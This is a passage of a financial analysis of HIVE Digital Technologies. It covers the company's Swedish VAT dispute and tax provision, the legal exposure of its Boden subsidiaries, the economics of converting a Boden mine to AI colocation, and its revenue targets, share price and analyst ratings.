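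| February and March 2023 | HIVE appealed against both | $40.9 million (about SEK 420 million) |
| December 2023 to March 2026 | The agency issued decisions on further periods | $80.5 million (SEK 765.6 million) |
| By July 2026 | HIVE lost in the Administrative Court and the Court of Appeal | |
| 20 July 2026 | HIVE asked the Supreme Administrative Court for permission to appeal | |
| August 2026 | HIVE recorded a provision for all periods to June 2026 | $84.7 million (SEK 822 million) |

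The claim grew because the agency applied the same reasoning to each new period while HIVE kept buying equipment and services.

The Supreme Administrative Court accepts only a small share of applications, mostly in cases where a ruling would guide lower courts. HIVE's Swedish lawyers told the company that the chance of a favourable outcome was remote. HIVE's best hope is probably the EU question, because a country's highest court must generally refer an unsettled point of EU law to the Court of Justice, while lower courts can usually choose whether to do so.

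HIVE has also complained to the European Commission about what it calls the Swedish courts' systemic refusal to refer such questions. The Commission can take Sweden to court, but it can't cancel HIVE's tax bill. In August HIVE was preparing to sue a Swedish government agency for damages. It had not said how much it would seek or whether it had filed the claim.

### The agency's review of other miners

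HIVE is one of many companies in this dispute. The agency examined 21 data centres between 2020 and 2023 and concluded that 18 had given misleading or incomplete information to obtain tax benefits. The additional tax came to about $90 million. The Energy Mag reported that of ten companies that appealed, eight lost, one won in part and one won outright. The two successes suggest that the result can depend on how a company ran its business.

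Karlgren's *Halv miljard in i razzia mot kryptoföretag* (2026) reported in June that further checks had added just over SEK 500 million. By September the agency was seeking $56 million from six companies in Boden, according to IceNews' *Six crypto firms ordered to pay $56M in additional taxes in Sweden* (2026). Crowdfund Insider's *Sweden Targets Boden Crypto Miners with Extra Tax Bills* put the sum at nearly SEK 540 million and linked one of the largest operators to HIVE. HIVE's provision is larger than this sum because it goes back to December 2020, so adding the two would count some tax twice.

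Patrik Lillqvist, the agency's head of intelligence, said the companies it inspected often used special arrangements to hide their mining. "You come to a society and steal from it," he said. The agency may have taken a milder view of HIVE, accepting that the company described most of its business openly but got the law wrong. The agency normally adds a 20% surcharge when a company gives it incorrect information about VAT, but surcharges make up only $1.5 million of HIVE's provision, or 2% of the disputed VAT.

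Northern Data, another data-centre company operating in Boden, faces a criminal investigation as well as proposed VAT bills of SEK 518 million. Prosecutors have proved nothing against it, and it says the authorities misunderstood its business. HIVE's appeals are in the administrative courts, which decide how much tax a company owes, not whether it committed a crime.

The dispute has been public in Boden since at least October 2024, when a headline on the *Bodens kommun* page of SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, identified HIVE as the company with the largest tax debts. The council still approved the sale of Hangar 326. The Energy Mag's *HIVE Wins Approval to Buy 32 MW Sweden Data Center* includes HIVE's claim that it has paid $60 million in taxes since 2018. That claim may have helped HIVE's case with local politicians, but it does not affect whether HIVE could reclaim this VAT.

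### What the provision means

A provision is a cost that a company records before paying it, when it thinks it will probably have to pay and can estimate the amount. If payment looks less likely, the company only describes the risk in the notes to its accounts. HIVE did this up to and including its March 2026 accounts, which mentioned both court defeats but still called payment "not probable".

HIVE changed its position one quarter later. The review delayed its results, according to The Energy Mag's *HIVE Digital Technologies Delays Quarterly Report Over Swedish Tax Accrual*. The provision consists of $76.6 million of VAT, $6.6 million of interest and the $1.5 million of surcharges. At a 25% rate, that much VAT implies about $306 million of purchases. The provision exceeded HIVE's revenue for the quarter and accounted for almost 60% of its $142.9 million net loss, but HIVE paid no cash. If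 HIVE won, it would reverse the provision and report a gain.

The balance should be somewhat higher in the September accounts because interest keeps accruing. It is best compared with June's SEK 822 million in kronor, since the dollar figure can change with the exchange rate even without a new decision. At the rate HIVE used in March, June's debt would have been $86.4 million.

Kilic has said that HIVE has not paid, does not plan to pay and will keep appealing. This can be consistent with accounts that treat payment as probable, because HIVE has to include its subsidiaries' debts in the group's accounts even if the parent company never pays them.

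### Which company owes the tax

Bikupa Datacenter AB and Bikupa Datacenter 2 AB owe the debt. In Sweden, a company doesn't normally have to pay the debts of its parent or other companies in its group, which is why HIVE's plan to buy the hangar through a separate entity matters.

At least three other Swedish companies owned by HIVE could have a role, and their latest available accounts run to March 2025. Bikupa Real Estate AB's annual report, *Årsredovisning* (2025), gives its business as owning and renting out property. Bikupa Holdings AB's *Årsredovisning* (2025) describes a plan for that company to become the parent of all HIVE's Swedish businesses. Buzz High Performance Computing AB's *Årsredovisning* (2025) describes a nearly empty company that may run data halls and own property.

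| Company | Total assets, March 2025 | Tax dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Bikupa Real Estate AB | SEK 35.4 million | SEK 5.2 million |
| Bikupa Holdings AB | SEK 122,041 | none reported |
| Buzz High Performance Computing AB | SEK 19,725 | none reported |

The accounts are too old to show which of the companies, if any, is buying Hangar 326. The land register or the council's papers should name the buyer. HIVE has not said which company will sign the lease.

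Bikupa Real Estate has its own VAT dispute, although its name and purpose would make it the obvious landlord. The sum is small, about four days of the expected rent at Boden. Its directors and an outside expert thought it had a good chance of winning, much as HIVE did in the larger cases. A lender would more readily accept a new company with no tax history.

### What the state could seize

A Swedish tax bill usually falls due while the taxpayer appeals. The taxpayer can ask for a deferral, but the tax agency may demand security, such as a bank guarantee. Valuno (2026), a listed Swedish company, reported in June that the agency had refused to defer its disputed VAT without security. HIVE said in March that similar demands had helped to make mining in Sweden potentially uneconomic. HIVE does not disclose in its accounts whether the agency has granted a deferral or received any security.

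If a company neither pays nor gets a deferral, the Swedish Enforcement Authority can seize its bank balances, its equipment and the money its customers owe it. It couldn't take the hangar from the municipal company that has been selling it, and it generally couldn't take it from a separate HIVE company either. But three things could still connect the debt to Big Boden:

- **The lease:** If one of the indebted companies signed it, the state could collect the rent. At $45 million a year, the whole provision would take less than two years to recover. HIVE can easily avoid this by using another company.
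- **The equipment:** A tenant's transformers and switchgear don't automatically become part of the building. If Bikupa Datacenter owns those in the hangar, the state could seize them even after another company buys the property.
- **The power:** If one of the indebted companies holds the grid contract, its bankruptcy could endanger the 32 megawatts on which the lease depends.

HIVE could move the equipment and the grid contract to the new landlord. But if the old company then went bankrupt, its administrator could try to reverse a transfer made for less than the assets were worth. Swedish law can allow administrators to look back several years at deals between related companies. A sale at an independently checked price would be safer, although some of the money might then go to the tax agency.

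### The reported reconstruction

The risk may be more immediate than HIVE's appeals suggest. Crowdfund Insider reports that Bikupa Datacenter, which it calls "Bikupan", has entered financial reconstruction because it can't pay the tax. The article gives no court or date, so the report needs checking against the records of the Swedish Companies Registration Office.

In a reconstruction, a court appoints someone to help a company reach a deal with its creditors while it keeps trading. Creditors generally can't seize its property during that time. The report could be true even though HIVE had $208 million in cash at the end of June, because HIVE may have decided not to give its subsidiary the money. In Sweden, directors can also become personally liable for a company's unpaid tax, and applying for reconstruction before the bill falls due can protect them.

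A reconstruction might help Boden if it settled the tax for less than the full amount. If the reconstruction failed, bankruptcy would probably follow. Depending on their terms, the $245 million of notes that HIVE sold in April and June might then let holders demand early repayment, as bonds often do when an important subsidiary becomes insolvent. Such a demand would be a much larger problem for HIVE than the tax.

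### VAT on the conversion

HIVE will also have to pay VAT on the new project, up to another $50 million during construction if the $200 million estimate excludes VAT and the standard rate applies to all of it. A landlord should be able to reclaim that VAT if it provides a taxable service to an ordinary business. AI colocation has an identifiable customer and a contract, so HIVE's case for reclaiming VAT would be much stronger than it was for mining.

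The refund could still arrive late if the agency examined every claim from a HIVE company. Borrowing $50 million for six months at 9% would cost about $2.3 million. Raising the $50 million could be harder than paying the interest, because the construction loan may not cover it.

### What a tenant or lender could ask for

The simplest protection is to make HIVE put everything the project needs into one company with no past liabilities before anyone commits money. The tenant and lender could require proof that this company owns the building and equipment, holds the grid contract and has no tax debts. They could also ban it from lending to the rest of the group or guaranteeing the group's debts.

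Swedish tax claims lost their general priority in bankruptcy in 2004, so a lender with an earlier mortgage on the property should be paid before the state if the landlord itself later owed tax. If Swedish law treats the colocation contract as a lease of property, the tenant could try to record it in the land register, which would help protect the tenant in a forced sale.

Northern Data's former controlling shareholder, the cryptocurrency company Tether, agreed to provide up to $200 million towards certain tax liabilities. The Boden tenant could seek a stronger promise by asking HIVE's Canadian parent for a similar guarantee, but the parent would then be promising to cover a bill that Kilic says HIVE does not plan to pay. HIVE would probably prefer to guarantee only that the tax claim won't interrupt the tenant's power or access to the building.

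## What the lease would change in HIVE's business

Big Boden's $45 million a year would add about 13% to HIVE's revenue, which was $84.9 million in the quarter to September 2026, or $340 million at an annual rate. High-performance computing brought in $8.8 million that quarter, or about $35 million at an annual rate, so the Boden tenant would pay HIVE more than all its AI customers did then.

HIVE would still be mainly a Bitcoin miner. With the Boden rent added to the September figures, HPC's share of revenue would rise from 10% to 21%. HIVE's signed GPU cloud contracts would change the mix more. If all of them were running and mining revenue stayed the same, HIVE would take in about $534 million a year, 8% of it from Boden.

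Boden's share of profit could be larger, because HIVE wouldn't have to buy the chips. The $70 million-a-year contract from August would leave HIVE roughly $11.5 million a year for interest, staff and profit after it wrote off the equipment and paid for space and power. Boden would leave about $20 million a year before interest if running costs took 25% of the rent and HIVE wrote off the conversion over 15 years.

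### The September quarter

HIVE's revenue beat analysts' average forecast of $79.4 million, according to Basis Desk, but was 2.7% lower than a year earlier. The table compares the quarter with the previous four. The 2025 totals come from Reuters' *HIVE Digital's Q2 revenue soars on bitcoin mining scale-up* (2025) and Quartr's *HIVE Digital Technologies (HIVE) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026). The March 2026 figures and the first HPC figure are calculated from growth rates that HIVE reported later.

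| Quarter ending | Total revenue | HPC revenue |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $87.3 million | $5.2 million |
| December 2025 | $93.1 million | $4.9 million |
| March 2026 | $71.8 million | $4.7 million |
| June 2026 | $79.1 million | $7.1 million |
| September 2026 | $84.9 million | $8.8 million |

HPC revenue hardly changed until HIVE installed a new cluster of Nvidia chips in Manitoba in the spring of 2026. Rent from Boden would bring in $11.25 million a quarter, more than HPC has earned in any quarter so far.

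HIVE lost $78.7 million, or 29 cents a share, in the September quarter. The loss included a $31.2 million write-down of mining machines, without which HIVE would still have lost $47.5 million. The write-down used no cash in the quarter, but HIVE had already paid for the machines, and the write-down was slightly larger than the $30.4 million left from mining revenue after electricity costs.

### Mining and colocation on the same 32 megawatts

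HIVE doesn't report what Big Boden earns from mining, so the best available comparison is a company average. Mining revenue of $76 million a quarter, less $45.6 million for electricity, leaves $30.4 million, or about $122 million a year. Across HIVE's roughly 440 megawatts of capacity, that is $0.28 million per megawatt a year.

The capacity figure looks about right. At five cents a kilowatt-hour, the quarter's electricity bill would pay for 413 megawatts running without a break.

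The next table applies that average to a 32-megawatt site. For colocation, it uses the earlier loan example, with running costs at 25% of rent and a ten-year loan of $160 million at 9%.

| A year on 32 megawatts | Mining, company average | Colocation at Big Boden |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $22.1 million | $45 million |
| Electricity or running costs | $13.3 million | $11.3 million |
| Left over | $8.8 million | $33.8 million |
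| Left over per megawatt | $0.28 million | $1.05 million |
| Loan payments | none | $24.9 million |
| Left after loan payments | $8.8 million | $8.8 million |

The match in the last row is a coincidence. Until HIVE repaid the loan, it would keep about as much cash from the AI tenant as an average HIVE mine of that size makes after paying for electricity. But the mining column overstates what a mine keeps because it leaves out staff, repairs and replacement machines, while the colocation column includes most running costs. After ten years, HIVE would also own the converted building free of debt.

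Converting the mine for colocation would require $200 million of new spending. Income before loan payments would be about $25 million a year higher than if HIVE left the mine as it is, so HIVE would need eight years to recover the cost, even without interest.

HIVE would probably give up less than $8.8 million a year of mining income at Big Boden. If the hall was using only 11.6 megawatts in the spring, the loss would be about $3 million at the company's average mining income per megawatt. Swedish electricity tax may make the real figure lower.

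#### How Bitcoin's price changes the comparison

In the September quarter, HIVE spent about $42,600 on electricity for each bitcoin it produced, and it sold or valued those coins at an average of $71,003. At the previous year's average price of $114,382, the same output would have left $22 million a year after electricity on 32 megawatts. Bitcoin would have to average about $151,000 for mining to match the $33.8 million from colocation.

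HIVE would probably need an even higher Bitcoin price than that, because when the price rises, other miners switch on more machines and each existing machine earns fewer coins.

The rent would give HIVE only limited protection if Bitcoin fell. If the price dropped 15% from $71,003 and HIVE mined the same amount, its mining revenue would fall by about $46 million a year, slightly more than the $45 million in annual rent expected from Boden.

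The next halving of miners' rewards, due in about April 2028, is a more predictable problem. Half of the September quarter's output at $71,003 a coin would bring in $38 million, less than the quarter's electricity bill. Some miners would shut down, which would give the rest a larger share, and Bitcoin's price might rise. But the halving could come around the time Boden's rent starts, when HIVE would have good reason to want income that doesn't depend on Bitcoin.

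### How HIVE adds up its AI revenue

In August HIVE included the Boden letter in its $155 million pipeline. Likewise adding the $45 million expected from Boden to November's $185 million of contracted GPU cloud revenue would give $230 million.

| Annualised revenue, November 2026 | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GPU cloud in operation | about $40 million | earned: customers are paying |
| GPU cloud not yet in operation | about $145 million | contracted: HIVE must deliver the service first |
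| Colocation at Big Boden | about $45 million | hoped for: letter of intent only |

HIVE was earning only 17% of the $230 million, compared with 23% of the August pipeline, because it had signed contracts faster than it had brought chips into operation. This is normal for a growing business, but it means a larger pipeline is a poor guide to the next quarter's revenue.

The $40 million is an annual figure based on HPC's rate in November, about $110,000 a day. HPC earned an average of about $96,000 a day in the September quarter. The Block reported in August that HIVE expected about $500,000 a day once it had delivered its second large cluster, which was due in the last quarter of 2026.

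Investors can check the pipeline against later results without relying on HIVE's definitions. If all $185 million of contracts ran for a full quarter, HPC revenue should be about $46 million. Boden would add another $11 million, which HIVE should be able to report separately because it would be colocation revenue.

### HIVE's record on its targets

In November 2025, HIVE was aiming for $750 million of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, according to Quartr's *HIVE Digital Technologies (HIVE) Q2 2026 earnings summary*. However, the target's two parts, $550 million from mining and $225 million from AI, add up to $775 million. The AI part included colocation for large technology companies as well as GPU cloud.

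The table sets HIVE's main targets and forecasts beside what had happened by November 2026.

| Set in | Target or forecast | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $550 million a year from mining by the end of 2026 | $304 million |
| November 2025 | $225 million a year from AI by the end of 2026 | $40 million in operation, $185 million contracted |
| November 2025 | 11,000 AI chips by the end of 2026 | about 5,500 active in August; about 9,900 with signed contracts |
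| February 2026 | $200 million a year from GPU cloud in a "blue sky" case | $40 million in operation, $185 million contracted |
| June 2026 | Cohere cluster in service between late 2026 and early 2027 | not yet in operation |
| August 2026 | $200 million a year from GPU cloud by the end of 2026 | $40 million in operation, $185 million contracted |
| August 2026 | Boden lease by the end of September | unsigned |
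| August 2026 | $700 million a year by the end of 2028 | two years left |

The chip counts are estimates. In August Pulse 2.0 reported about 7,800 active and contracted chips, including 2,304 for Cohere, which leaves about 5,500 active. A second Canadian contract, announced days later, brings the total to about 9,900. HIVE had 5,000 chips in November 2025, so by August it had put only about 500 of the planned 6,000 extra chips into operation.

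Mining fell short mostly because Bitcoin's price fell. At the previous year's price, the September quarter's output would have brought in $490 million a year, much closer to the target. HIVE had also planned to raise its computing power for mining to 35 exahashes per second (an exahash is a million trillion guesses). It averaged 24 in the June quarter, according to TheEnergyMag, slightly below the 25 it had reached the previous autumn. The planned growth depended on another 100 megawatts in Paraguay, where HIVE was still working in November towards a substation expansion.

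The AI target is harder to judge because "annualised revenue" could mean revenue from signed contracts or only from services already running. By November, HIVE's signed contracts were within $15 million of its $200 million target, but its running services had reached only a fifth of it. To meet the target with running services, HIVE would have to start both large Canadian clusters before the new year and find another $15 million of business. In June, the news site ZippFeed quoted Holmes as saying the Cohere cluster could start in early 2027, so HIVE will probably miss the target if only running services count.

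HIVE has also become more ambitious as the deadline has approached. In February, Kilic called $200 million a "blue sky" scenario and said the company would keep to its baseline projections, according to MarketBeat, a stock-market news site. By August, HIVE had made $200 million its official year-end target. New contracts gave it some reason for the change, but the higher target left less room for delay.

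Kilic's price forecasts have been better than the delivery dates. HIVE had assumed $20 million a year per 1,000 chips, and by February it had a contract worth $15 million for 500, which is 50% more per chip than it had assumed. The two large contracts since then pay over $30 million per 1,000. Newer chips cost more, so some of the increase goes to Nvidia.

If Boden follows the same pattern, $45 million may be a fair estimate of the yearly rent, but the data centre may open later than HIVE expects. The evidence from GPU cloud is only a rough guide, because colocation has different customers and prices.

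HIVE also has a history of setting AI revenue goals well above its results. In 2023, when the company changed its name from HIVE Blockchain Technologies, Kilic described a goal of $100 million a year, which Blockworks covered in *Crypto miner Hive CEO anticipates $100M annual revenue from GPU computing*. In the financial year to March 2026, HIVE's HPC revenue was a record $19.5 million, less than a fifth of that goal.

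#### The $700 million target

HIVE would need contracts worth another $515 million a year to go from $185 million to $700 million. At the August contract's price per chip, that would take about 15,400 more chips and $1.36 billion of equipment, nearly three times HIVE's stock-market value on 9 November.

Power would be less of a problem. At 2.5 kilowatts each, the extra chips would need about 38 megawatts. HIVE has far more than that in Canada, though much of that capacity still needs converting. Morton reported Holmes's claim that the Canadian sites could support more than 120,000 chips within two years.

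Money is the tighter limit. If lenders covered 80% of the equipment cost, HIVE would still need about $272 million. Custom deposits could provide part of that, as they did in August. Raising the full amount by selling new shares at $1.81 would mean issuing 150 million, which would increase the share count by 55%.

Rent from Boden would cover less than a tenth of the gap, even if HIVE counted colocation towards the target.

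### What investors make of it

HIVE's shares fell only 1.7%, from $1.81 to $1.78, in after-hours trading on 9 November after the company reported its results. HIVE had beaten the revenue forecast but reported another large loss, and investors had known about the expected $45 million a year since August.

The larger fall came earlier. The shares traded at about $3.32 on 18 September, according to Hupp (2026), in *HIVE Digital Technologies (NASDAQ:HIVE) Trading 6.6% Higher*, so they had lost 45% by the day of the results. HIVE's date for signing the Boden lease passed during that time, but the wider market also fell. International Business Times' *Hut 8 Shares Fall 10 Percent as Crypto and AI Infrastructure Stocks* (2026) described weakness across Bitcoin and AI infrastructure companies in mid-October. Walen (2026), in *HIVE Digital Technologies (NASDAQ:HIVE) Shares Down 8.9% Following Insider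 Selling*, linked one day's drop to share sales by insiders. It is therefore unclear from the share price alone how much the missing lease contributed to the fall.

Most analysts were far more optimistic than the market. In *HIVE Digital Technologies (NASDAQ:HIVE) Earns Buy Rating from Canaccord Genuity Group*, Byerly (2026) collected the following ratings in October.

| Firm | Latest rating | Price target | Date |
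|---|---|---|---|
| Canaccord Genuity | buy | $10.00 | 19 October |
| Chardan Capital | buy | $7.50 | 16 September |
| Rosenblatt Securities | buy | $6.00 | 20 August |
| HC Wainwright | buy | $7.00 | 17 August |
| Weiss Ratings | sell | none given | 14 August |
| Wall Street Zen | strong sell | none given | 12 July |

The average target was $6.95, almost four times the price on 9 November. All these ratings came before the November results, and all but Canaccord's came before the October fall. Investment banks can also earn fees by selling shares and bonds for the companies their analysts cover, so high targets deserve some caution. Weiss relies heavily on financial measures such as past profits, so a company with HIVE's losses tends to score badly.

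Before the shares fell, Situational Awareness LP, a specialist fund founded by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had bought more of them. It raised its holding by 169% in the June quarter to 9.1 million shares, Lincoln (2026) reported in *HIVE Digital Technologies Ltd. $HIVE Shares Purchased by Situational Awareness LP*. That was about 3.4% of the company. The disclosure covers the position at the end of June, before HIVE missed the lease date, and the fund may have sold since.

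The optimistic view of Boden depends on how investors value long leases. In August, Kilic quoted a valuation of 11 times revenue for comparable companies. At that multiple, $45 million of rent would be worth $495 million, about as much as all of HIVE was worth on 9 November. Subtracting $200 million for the conversion leaves $295 million, or $1.09 a share. A signed lease could therefore move the share price a good deal, especially if a strong tenant committed for ten years.

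That valuation depends on a multiple from before the autumn decline. At ten times the $33.8 million left after running costs, the data centre would be worth $338 million. Subtracting the cost of the conversion leaves $138 million, or about 51 cents a share. Investors should also discount that figure for the chance that HIVE never signs the lease and for the wait until the rent begins.

HIVE lost $221.6 million in the two quarters to September 2026, or about $106 million without the tax provision and the write-down of mining machines. The $8.8 million a year that HIVE might keep from Boden after loan payments would offset only a small part of losses that large.

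The fall in HIVE's share price also means that funding Boden with new shares would dilute existing shareholders more. At the past year's high of $6.30, HIVE could have raised the $40 million it may contribute by issuing about 6 million shares instead of 22 million.
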